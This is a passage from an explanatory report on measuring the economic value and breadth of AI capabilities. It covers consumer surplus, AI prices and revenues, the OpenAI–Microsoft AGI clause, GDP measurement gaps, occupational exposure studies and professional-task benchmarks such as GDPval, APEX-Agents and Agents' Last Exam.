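| Consumer surplus | $1.7 million | $4.4 million |

Spending on translation falls by 69% while clients' surplus more than doubles. Someone who judged the system by its sales would conclude that it had become less important, although it does four times as much of the same work. The same effect makes farming a small part of a modern economy when valued at new weights.

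Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year for a given level of performance, and cites other estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used more than 21,000 posted prices from 86 providers and found that quality-adjusted prices fell much more slowly, by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. One likely reason for the difference is that Epoch AI followed the cheapest model at each score, while many buyers use more expensive ones. Zhu's result also depends on which tests are used to measure quality. Leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data changed it by 0.49 log points a year.

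Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and newer "reasoning" models write so many more tokens per task that they cancelled out the drop in price per token. The cost of a finished task matters more than the cost of a token or an exam answer to anyone comparing AI with a paid worker. Nils Lehr pointed out in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy.

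### Revenue and the $100 billion definition

Revenue depends on who can charge for a capability as well as on what it can do. By Collis's figures, AI companies earned about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States in 2024, so users received about 93% of the $104 billion in combined user benefit and company revenue. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their $172 billion estimate with consumer revenues of about $14 billion worldwide in 2025. They also cite the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators kept only around 3% of the social returns from major technological advances.

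AI companies' revenues have since grown rapidly. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing covered in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter, almost three times as much as a year before, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). These figures include sales to businesses, so they are not directly comparable with the consumer survey.

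Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, but that doesn't mean its models could do twelve times as many kinds of work. Its revenue lead over OpenAI also doesn't show that its models are 70% more capable, and part of that lead may come from differences in accounting. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Axios, 2026) reports that a widely repeated figure of $70 billion for OpenAI had counted sales through partners in full, which is how Anthropic counts its own.

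Revenue also includes money that companies quickly spend on costs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in that same quarter. Profit subtracts these costs, but it is an even worse guide to capability because it depends on how much competition a company faces. If several companies sold systems that could do every job, competition might eliminate almost all of their profits.

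Profit nevertheless became part of the best-known contractual definition of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the two companies needed a test they could apply. In December 2024, The Information reported that their agreement defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

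The wording required only the ability to generate the profits, which left room for argument about when OpenAI had met the requirement. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. Fletcher and Khan (2026) note in *Pathways to AGI* that such a threshold changes both companies' incentives even when the technology stays the same, and may reward delay or vagueness about what the systems can do.

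The AGI clause was later dropped. On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement under which OpenAI's payments to it continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Willison interpreted the amendment as ending the clause, and The Decoder also reported that it was gone.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at a briefing that September that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Declares “AGI Era” With Astra Launch*. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for that quarter was $10.9 billion. The loss has little bearing on whether he was right, because a company can lose money on a very capable system by spending heavily to build the next one.

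### Why GDP leaves out much of the value

GDP adds up what people and organizations pay for final goods and services, so it captures little of the benefit of a free product. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, cite 2025 figures of 15.5 million paying ChatGPT subscribers and an estimated 400 million weekly users, which means about 96% of users paid nothing. AI can even lower measured output. If someone replaces a paid tutor with a free chatbot, GDP falls unless they spend the money on something else.

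When a business pays for AI, it buys an intermediate input, something used up in making another product. The purchase adds to GDP only through the final product, and official records may not show how AI changed the way that product was made. Coyle and Poquiz compare this with the arrival of steam engines. Statistics of the kind used today would have recorded more engines and more cotton cloth, but not the move of production into factories.

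Measuring quality is a third difficulty. To calculate real output, statisticians divide spending by a price index. If the index misses improvements in quality, it falls too slowly and output appears to grow too slowly. Zhu found that the methods statistical agencies use for software would show AI prices falling by only 0.10 log points a year, against 0.73 after adjusting for quality. If spending on AI stayed the same for a year, measured AI output would rise by about 10% under the first index and double under the second.

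The economists Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey have tried to measure the missing output. Americans spend about $250 billion a year on AI computing, and GDP includes this, according to a summary of their work on the blog Conversable Economist (2026). But each dollar buys more computing every year, and better algorithms get more out of the same computing. Allowing for both, Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US AI production grew by over 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025, according to the key findings reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026). Their estimate measures the quantity of AI output, which is a poor guide to how much better off it makes people, because the extra output may be worth very little per unit, as in Trammell's example of oceans of orange juice.

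GDP even misses some of the value of building AI. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) gives a simplified example. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and has them made abroad. It pays $10,000 for a chip and sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000. An American data centre then buys the chip, inside a server, for $50,000. Statisticians subtract the full $50,000 as an import but never record Nvidia's $30,000 contribution as an export. Epoch AI estimates that this lowered measured US growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year. Correcting this omission would improve the figures for chip design but would not show what people do with the chips.

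### Breaking the total down by use

A surplus of $183 billion could come from one very popular use or from thousands of different ones. The March 2026 survey provides some evidence on this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people what they used AI for and tested whether each use was associated with a higher valuation, controlling for the other uses and personal characteristics.

| Use | Share of respondents | Higher valuation of AI? |
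|---|---|---|
| Seeking information | 84% | Yes |
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring | 55% | Yes |
| Writing | 54% | No clear link |
| Technical help, such as programming | 40% | Yes |
| Images, video and other media | 36% | No clear link |
| Self-expression, such as chat and games | 22% | Weak link |

The average respondent reported about three of the six uses, and several of the uses seem to add value separately. This is modest evidence of breadth, though better than the total provides. It does not show how the $183 billion divides among the uses. Researchers could find out by offering people money to give up AI for one use at a time. The amounts might not add up to the total, because someone who could no longer ask AI for facts might value its practical advice more.

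Even a full breakdown would measure how widely AI helps people, not how many jobs it can do. About half of the respondents used AI at work, but the median respondent estimated that it supported only 10% of their work. A system that only answered factual questions could be worth billions of dollars to people in hundreds of occupations without being able to do any of their jobs.

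## Rating occupations by how much of their work AI could do

An occupation's exposure is an estimate, based on job descriptions, of how much of its work AI could do or speed up. Exposure studies cover nearly every occupation, so they are a more direct way than user surveys to estimate the range of jobs AI can do. Researchers usually take each occupation's tasks from O*NET and have experts, crowd workers or an AI model rate every task against a written rubric. They average the ratings within each occupation, then weight the occupations by employment to get a figure for the whole workforce.

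### From whole occupations to tasks

In the best-known early forecast, *The Future of Employment* (2013; journal version 2017), Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations, estimating the probability that computers could take over each of 702 in the US. They labelled some occupations by hand as automatable or not, then used a statistical classifier to extend the labels to the rest. They expected machines to have most trouble with perception and manipulation, creative intelligence and social intelligence. They concluded that about 47% of US employment was at risk.

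Many readers took this as a forecast of job losses. ITIF (2022), a technology think tank, summarized it as a prediction that 47% of US jobs "would likely be eliminated" within 20 years, although Frey and Osborne had estimated which jobs computers could do. The 20 years are not over, but the early losses were small. Cedefop's *Assessing the employment impact of technological change and automation* found that employment in the occupations rated fully automatable fell by an average of 2% in five years.

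*Behind the headline number* attributes much of the problem to the hand labels, which were subjective judgements that an entire occupation was automatable. Cedefop cites studies that account for the mix of tasks within each occupation and put only 9% to 14% of occupations at high risk of automation.

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, rated tasks instead. They asked whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could at least halve the time a person needs for a task without lowering the quality. Their three scores treat the answers differently:

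| Rating | Meaning | α | β | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | No such saving, or worse quality | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E1 | The model alone could halve the time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E2 | The model could halve the time with extra software built on it | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, with double weight for those that O*NET calls core tasks. Suppose an occupation has ten equally weighted tasks, two rated E1, four rated E2 and four rated E0. Its exposure is 20% by α, 40% by β and 60% by ζ.

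The headline figures vary just as much. Using β, 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The share of workers with over half their tasks exposed was 3% using α and 49% using ζ. *GPTs are GPTs*, the version published in *Science* in 2024, reports that 1.8% of jobs have over half their tasks exposed without extra software, and just over 46% do with it. Most of the exposure in these studies therefore depended on software that raters had to imagine.

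The raters were the researchers, contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, and GPT-4. When asked whether a model alone could halve the time a task takes, people and GPT-4 gave the same answer for 81% of tasks. But each said yes for only about 15% of tasks, and they would have agreed about 75% of the time if they had picked that many at random. The correlation between their ratings was only 0.22, though it rose to 0.65 when the ratings also counted tasks that a model could do in half the time with extra software.

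Even generous task ratings imply that AI can do very few whole jobs. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, added up the ratings by employment. It found that AI had no potential to replace workers in 29% of jobs and could automate less than half of the activities in another 29%. AI could do all the work without significant oversight in only about 1% of jobs.

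### What people use a chatbot for

Records of actual use avoid some of this guesswork. The Anthropic Economic Index matches real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to O*NET tasks. For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from one week in February. Across all editions, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49% of jobs. But use was concentrated in computing and mathematical tasks, which made up 35% of conversations on the Claude website. The ten most common tasks accounted for 19% of conversations there, down from 24% three months earlier.

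Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) combined these records with the ratings from Eloundou and colleagues to calculate "observed exposure". A task counts fully if people mostly hand it over to Claude and half if they work on it with Claude. The paper found that language models could in theory speed up 94% of the work in computing and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure was 33%. It was 75% for computer programmers and zero for the 30% of workers whose tasks rarely or never appeared in the records, such as cooks and lifeguards.

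Usage records alone cannot explain this gap. For example, raters judged that a model could speed up authorizing drug refills for pharmacies, but Anthropic had never observed Claude doing it. The model might not be good enough at the task, or law and office routine might keep people from trying it.

Records of Claude use support the ratings in one respect. About 97% of use was for tasks that raters had called feasible, although only about half of all tasks had that rating. This doesn't show how well Claude does those tasks.

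For the latest edition, published in June, Anthropic (2026) also asked roughly 9,700 users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were generally higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure. People with at least 15 years' experience gave a share about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year. Asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that needs judgement and an understanding of context. Computing and mathematics workers were heavily overrepresented, making up about 30% of respondents compared with 4% of US workers.

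### Comparing AI with human abilities

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, criticized the first edition of Anthropic's index because it covered only chats and did not compare AI with the full range of abilities that jobs require. The OECD prefers to start from human abilities because they change little over time, so the same scale stays useful as AI improves.

In June 2025, the OECD published AI Capability Indicators for nine abilities, including social interaction, creativity and robot intelligence. Each has a five-level scale that ends at full human equivalence. AI systems at the time were between levels 2 and 3.

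*The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) compares AI's capability levels with those each occupation requires. A smaller gap means higher exposure. The OECD found the smallest gaps in routine information processing and administrative work, and the largest in occupations that depend on contextual judgement, understanding other people, complex decisions and responsibility.

Nine separate levels describe breadth better than a single percentage. Ackerman's objection to human ability tests still applies, though, because an AI system might have the required level of each ability but be unable to combine them at work as a person usually can.

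### Workers grade the answers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), an MIT study, had experienced workers grade finished work, which none of the methods above checks. The researchers began with 18,786 O*NET tasks and kept the 63% for which GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 turned these tasks into short assignments that included all the necessary information and required only a written answer. The researchers then collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

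The graders were US residents with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each confirmed that an assignment was realistic and representative, then scored answers from five models. The researchers did not tell the graders that AI had written the answers. The first version, in April 2026, had about 17,000 ratings, and the July revision has 60,845, covering 6,648 tasks.

| Score | Meaning | Share of answers |
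|---|---|---|
| 9 | Usable without edits, superior quality | 27% |
| 8 | Usable without edits, average quality | 23% |
| 7 | Usable without edits, minimally sufficient | 10% |
| 1 to 6 | Needs edits or rework | 40% |

In all, 60% of answers scored at least 7. In the revised data, only a tenth of answers were just minimally sufficient, and half were at least as good as average work. *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* (Bove, 2026) covered the first version, with a headline describing AI as "just 'minimally sufficient'" most of the time.

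A widely quoted figure of 65% also comes from the first version, in which Mertens and colleagues estimated that the best models' success on tasks that take people three to four hours rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. The figure covers only tasks of that length and counts any score of at least 7 as a success, so it is not the share of all tasks that AI can do. At every task length, well under half of the answers from all models scored 9. In the revision, the best models' success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to over 70% over the same period.

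Longer tasks were only slightly harder for the models. The revised estimates imply that if the success rate on a task is 60%, it would be about 53% on a task ten times as long. The slope in METR's tests on research and software tasks was four times as steep, which would lower the rate to about 34%. Mertens and colleagues call their pattern a "rising tide" because models improved on tasks of all lengths at once instead of suddenly mastering one group.

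The flat slope also means that a small rise in success corresponds to a large increase in task length, so progress looks dramatic when measured by length. The length of task that the best models could do at a given success rate doubled about every 2.7 months, but at a required success rate of 80% it never exceeded about five minutes. Mertens and colleagues prefer to track success itself, and estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that trend continued, models would succeed on most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, which the researchers consider an upper bound. The newest models they tested are now more than a year old, so the measured success rates probably understate what current systems can do.

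The results by type of work are the most direct evidence of how general the systems are. Across 22 groups of occupations, success rates ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair. Computing and management were both at 56%, and construction was at 68%. The rates would probably vary much more if the systems were good at programming and little else.

The study tested only the written part of each occupation. It could include a mechanic's inspection report but not the engine repair. Every assignment had the same form, a short description followed by a written answer, so the even results across occupations could come from one widely useful skill. The averages combine 41 models and do not describe any single system, although newer models improved by similar amounts in most groups.

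### Help, replacement and the rest of the job

Exposure studies cover more occupations than any other method because rating a task description takes little work. Mertens and colleagues had to collect real answers, but still covered about ten times as many occupations as GDPval, OpenAI's test on professional tasks.

A description can leave out part of what the work involves. O*NET links casino cashiers and online merchants to the same activity, carrying out financial transactions, although the cashiers handle money in person. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their raters were more familiar with language models than with many of the occupations. The study's scores also did not account for how important each task was, and barbers were rated as fairly exposed.

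Lists of tasks also tend to omit the work of coordinating them. Eloundou and colleagues concede that if occupations do not divide into separate tasks, their analysis "would largely be invalidated." The MIT assignments excluded work that requires opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people. If a job consists of ten tasks and a system has an independent 70% chance of doing each one acceptably, it will complete all ten only about 3% of the time. A human worker would often notice that the fourth task had gone wrong before starting the fifth, but rating the tasks separately does not measure that ability.

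Eloundou and colleagues define exposure without distinguishing between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. If AI halves the time an accountant needs for every task, the accountant's exposure is 100%, but someone still has to do the other half of the work. An exposure score therefore can't serve as the pass mark in the measured share.

Defenders reply that exposure scores are meant to show where AI could matter before anyone can observe its effects. Eloundou and colleagues state that they do not predict when firms will adopt AI. Massenkoff and McCrory argue that a measure chosen in advance could identify vulnerable jobs before displacement becomes visible and would make later comparisons more reliable. Mertens and colleagues add that many workplaces judge the finished product, not how someone made it.

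This is a good reason to use the scores to decide which occupations to watch or test first, provided they rank occupations correctly. Evidence that they do is limited. Massenkoff and McCrory compared both measures with the US government's projections of job growth from 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every extra 10 percentage points of observed exposure, but the ratings from Eloundou and colleagues alone showed no such relationship.

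## Tests on samples of professional tasks

Researchers can also test whether AI can do an occupation's work by giving it some of that work and asking people in the occupation to judge the result. The MIT study used short written assignments. Other tests use longer professional tasks, with spreadsheets, slides and design files. These cover fewer occupations but more closely resemble the work employers pay for.

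### How OpenAI built GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this kind. It covers the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, including manufacturing, finance and health care. In each sector, it includes about five of the mostly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages. GPT-4o labelled every O*NET task as digital or not, and an occupation counted as mostly computer-based if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by importance, relevance and frequency.

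This left 44 occupations whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year, including software developers, film editors, social workers and concierges. The sample covers only well-paid computer work, so roofers were ineligible regardless of their number.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, usually some reference files, and the deliverable the professional produced. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. The manager gets a spreadsheet of prices, must look up the relevant World Health Organization standards, and hands in an Excel file.

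At least three people reviewed every task. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and OpenAI has published 220 of them, five per occupation. The paper gives the average length as 7 hours of expert work in its text and 8.6 hours in an appendix table. The median is 4 hours, but a few very long tasks raise the average, and the longest took 605 hours.

### What the graders decided

Patwardhan and colleagues tested seven models on the 220 public tasks. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts from the relevant occupation graded each attempt, which gives 1,980 comparisons per model. The experts saw the request, the files and the unlabelled deliverables, and said which deliverable they preferred or called a tie. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The grading was not perfectly blind, because graders could sometimes recognise a model by its style, and Grok's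 deliverables occasionally included its name.

Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the October 2025 results, with graders rating its work as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The best models came close to the experts in government, retail and wholesale trade, but all of them did poorly in some other sectors. They did best on tasks of under two hours and worse as tasks got longer.

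The 47.6% figure counts ties as successes. This is reasonable if the standard is matching a professional, but it can hide differences between models. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham reported in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%, while GPT-5.2 won 50% and tied 21%. The Pro model led by 10 points on wins alone and by 3 points with ties included.

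Experts often disagreed about which deliverable was better. Patwardhan and colleagues gave each pair of graders a score of 1 if they reached the same verdict, 0 if they reached opposite ones, and 0.5 if only one of them called a tie. The average score was 71%. Graders who tossed a coin between the two deliverables would average 50%.

In a simplified model, one deliverable really is better and each grader independently recognizes it with probability q. Two graders then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 71% when q is about 82%. At that value of q, a system whose work was better on every task would win only about 82% of comparisons. Ties complicate the calculation, but the practical maximum win rate is probably well below 100%.

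### Bad mistakes and the cost of checking

An average win rate doesn't show how bad the losses are, so Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review the work that GPT-5 had lost with. The most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but not as good as the original expert's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were catastrophic, meaning the work was harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the original expert's.

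Since GPT-5 lost at most about 61% of its comparisons, catastrophic errors affected at most about 2% of its work. At that rate, someone who handed in one such task every working day would make a catastrophic error about every 11 weeks. The experts' deliverables did not go through this second check, so we can't say whether professionals make catastrophic errors less often.

The possibility of such errors means that someone has to check the work. GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times as fast as the experts, but Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated the time for an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

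expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's time, R is the time to review its work, H is the time the expert would need alone, and w is the model's win rate, which the paper defines as the share of its work that graders rated better than the expert's. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes and w was 39%, so the expected time per task with the model is 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as the expert working alone.

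The model saves time only if w × H is greater than M + R, which here means winning at least 28% of the time. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, so it would have slowed the expert down. These figures don't account for catastrophic errors that the reviewer misses.

### Does GDPval still separate the leading models?

Scores rose quickly after the first results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives these figures for April 2026:

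| Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

The top five models score within 5 points of each other. If each of the 220 public tasks counts as one independent observation, a score near 84% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Repeating attempts and giving every model the same tasks make comparisons somewhat more precise, but the test can no longer rank the leaders with much confidence. It still separated them from Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI did not include GDPval in the results tables for GPT-6 Astra that September.

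The later scores may also be slightly too high. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the tasks are set at a time that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

Even so, the rise from 47.6% to 84.9% in about six months is large. If w were 84.9%, counting ties as usable work, and the other times stayed the same, the expected time would fall to about 175 minutes. The expert would be 2.3 times as fast and would spend over 60% of those 175 minutes on review.

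One way to keep using the tasks is to compare models with each other instead of with people. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, does this by using results on the public tasks to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Claude Opus 5.5 is first on its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, with a rating of 1866. These ratings show how the models compare with each other, but not how they compare with a professional.

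This version also relies on an AI judge, which Brand and Burnham identified as Gemini 3 Pro in February. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, 5 percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. It agreed with them less often when grading the most capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect to evidence that models tend to favour their own answers.

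### Messier files and harder tasks

GDPval gives the model everything it needs and little else, whereas in APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor, the model has to find the relevant information among other files. The test has 480 tasks, split equally among investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. In one task, the model has to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European privacy law. The simulated file system for this task contains details of the breach and articles on the law, but also an unrelated client's files and the privacy laws of other places.

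The tasks take a professional about 2 hours, and the model has no access to the web. An AI grader checks the answer against a list of specific facts that a professional wrote. According to *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026), a run passes only if the grader accepts the deliverable, with no partial credit.

In February 2026, the top score on APEX-Agents was 30%, from Claude Opus 4.6, while the top score on GDPval was 74%. This gap doesn't mean that consulting and law were much harder for AI than the work in GDPval. The APEX-Agents tasks were shorter, but the people who wrote them had used language models to help make them harder, and Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how much this made the tasks differ from ordinary work. Passing also meant satisfying a rubric rather than matching a professional's work, and a professional might miss some of the required facts too.

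The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and a procedure to follow, probably lowered scores as well. It offered 79 tools, many of which duplicated what the models could already do with ordinary code.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, uses longer projects and a wider range of software. The researchers asked experts for projects they had already completed, which had often taken days or weeks. The collection has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields of non-physical work, and the researchers keep about 90% of them private so that developers can't train on them. Many tasks need professional programs for engineering, animation or brain imaging.

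Code does most of the grading, by comparing the result with a hidden reference. Many tasks have a basic condition that the work must meet to score any points. A plan for a machine tool, for example, scores zero if the tool would collide with something, however accurate the rest of the plan is. Grading by code avoids much of the disagreement between human graders, but it excludes work whose quality cannot be reduced to a measurable result.

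The public tasks come in three tiers. Near-Term has tasks partly within reach of current systems, Full-Spectrum has at least one task from each of the 55 fields, and Last-Exam has the hardest tasks. The next table gives the share of tasks each system completed in full. The GPT-5.5 results are from Sun and colleagues' June 2026 paper, and the others are from *Agents' Last Exam*, a leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, which helped fund the test.

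| Tier | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 52.2% | 53.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 30.9% | 32.7% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0% | 10.5% | 15.8% |
| All, counting each task once | 152 | 24.0% | 34.2% | 38.2% |

OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a much higher figure of 59.3%, which is the average score with partial credit. The same model completed 34.2% of the tasks. Partial credit helps track progress, but an employer who needs a working design may get little value from one that is 59% right.

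A newer version of the test has 122 public tasks. GPT-6 Astra completes 42.6% of them, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. The same model scored 8 points lower on the earlier set of tasks. The current leaders are GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9% and Qwen 4 at 46.7%. One task is worth 0.8 points, so the test can't reliably separate these three, but it leaves far more room for improvement than GDPval.

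### Breadth in the tasks and breadth in the results

In these tests a single model attempts work from many occupations, but its average score doesn't show how its successes are spread across them. A system could score 84% on GDPval by matching the experts on 84% of the tasks in every occupation, or by matching them on every task in 37 occupations and none in the other seven.

Results for each occupation would settle this, but each occupation has only five public tasks, so one task changes its score by 20 points. Agents' Last Exam has the same problem. The 122 tasks in the newer version include 19 in business and finance but only 2 in law and 1 in the social sciences. APEX-Agents has 160 law tasks, enough to measure legal work fairly well, but covers only three fields.

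The results so far suggest that performance varies widely between fields. In the first runs of Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 averaged roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, but below 25% in education. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is partly because training gives models much more practice with tools in fields close to programming. They also found that about three quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, which they attribute mainly to a lack of specialist knowledge.

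Developers also train models for professional work. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra had "targeted training for professional environments". Such training makes the model more useful, but it also makes a high score weaker evidence that the model could learn unfamiliar jobs.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, measured how much of the economy's work such tests cover. They collected 43 benchmarks for AI agents, sampled 10,288 tasks from them, and had GPT-5 match each task to the job families and work activities in O*NET. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5 on about 90% of the matches they checked.

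| | Share of job families | Share of work activities |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval's public tasks | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| All 43 benchmarks together | 56.5% | 85.4% |

The percentages correspond to 11 and 13 of O*NET's 23 job families (occupational domains), and to 24 and 35 of its 41 general work activities. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary of the study, describes 47.8% and 56.5% as shares of work activities, but in the paper they are shares of occupational domains. Patwardhan and colleagues themselves counted 26 of the 41 activities in GDPval.

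GDPval covered more job families than any other single benchmark, and adding the other 42 benchmarks brought in only two more. Some of the missing families consist mainly of physical work, which few of these benchmarks include. A family counts as covered if even one task matches it, so the figures also overstate how thoroughly the benchmarks cover the other families. GDPval's public tasks include only 208 (14%) of the 1,470 O*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted.

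Coverage is also uneven. The summary counts 8,622 examples that match computing and mathematical occupations, which employ 5.2 million Americans, and 3,186 that match office and administrative support, which employs 18.2 million. Legal work is about 70% digital but accounts for only 0.3% of the examples. Wang and colleagues think developers choose fields where instructions are easy to write and answers are easy to check. The benchmarks also rarely test interaction with other people, although nearly every job involves it.

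### What a task leaves out of a job

GDPval's request for a medical equipment quote already states what the client needs. A real account manager would first have to find this out, and the client might not be sure. Professionals judged 89% of GDPval's requests to be well specified, which makes grading fairer but removes some of the work involved in the job.

Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving GPT-5 requests that were on average 42% as long as the originals. These left out details such as where to find data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse and had particular trouble working out the context. Newer models may handle such requests better. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. GDPval can't measure how well a model asks questions, because nobody is there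 to answer them.

GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on communication between people, on extensive unwritten knowledge or on a company's own software. The account manager, for example, might have to persuade the warehouse to promise a delivery date or ask a superior to approve a discount. Brand and Burnham add that none of the benchmarks they reviewed places its tasks within a company's wider policies and strategy. Their review included the Remote Labor Index, a test made from freelance projects.

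The lack of revision could make the AI look better or worse than it is. Clients often ask for changes, and a system that writes a good first draft might handle them badly. But feedback could also improve a poor draft, and Patwardhan and colleagues point out that their time estimates ignore this, which probably makes the models look worse.

Responsibility may be the hardest part of the job to reproduce in a test. If the price in the quote is too low, the account manager has to explain the loss and perhaps renegotiate with the client, but a grader loses nothing by preferring the wrong spreadsheet. Brand and Burnham note that little is known about whether graders judge as a paying customer would or respond to superficial qualities. A grader with an hour may also miss an error that appears only when someone uses the work.

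High scores are therefore good evidence that AI can produce many of the documents and files that professionals are paid for, but weaker evidence that it can do their jobs. Brand and Burnham expect that AI systems with very high scores would change these professions much as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

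### Leading and lagging indicators

OpenAI argues that tasks are still worth testing because the alternative evidence comes too late. Patwardhan and colleagues call adoption rates, usage patterns and AI's contribution to GDP growth "lagging indicators". Electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because laws, habits and ways of working had to change first. A capability test is meant to be a leading indicator, showing what AI could do before employers have reorganized around it.

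The argument is sound about timing. GDPval can test a new model within weeks, while employment figures would show nothing about a model released last month. But a leading indicator also has to predict later changes, and GDPval is too new to have much of a record of doing so. Its scores rose in 2025, well before anyone could have observed the slow changes they are supposed to predict.

Sun and colleagues offer a different explanation for the same gap between test results and economic change. They think AI has not transformed core industries, despite passing one benchmark after another, largely because the benchmarks did not measure sustained, valuable work. They expect that progress on a more realistic test would "begin to register as real economic transformation".

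The two explanations lead to different predictions. If slow adoption is the main obstacle, AI should do well as soon as a firm gives it a worker's job, even if most firms haven't tried this yet. If the tests leave out what makes the work difficult, AI should do much worse in the job than its test scores suggest.

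## Trials that put AI in a worker's place

Researchers can test these two explanations by giving AI the work of a real freelancer or employee and judging the result as the client or employer would. Because the researchers hand over the work themselves, slow adoption can't explain a failure. They have run such trials with finished freelance projects, their own jobs and simulated offices.

### Projects from real freelancers

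The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that produces data for training and testing AI. The researchers hired 358 experienced freelancers through the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They then added some projects from elsewhere and removed unsuitable ones, leaving 240.

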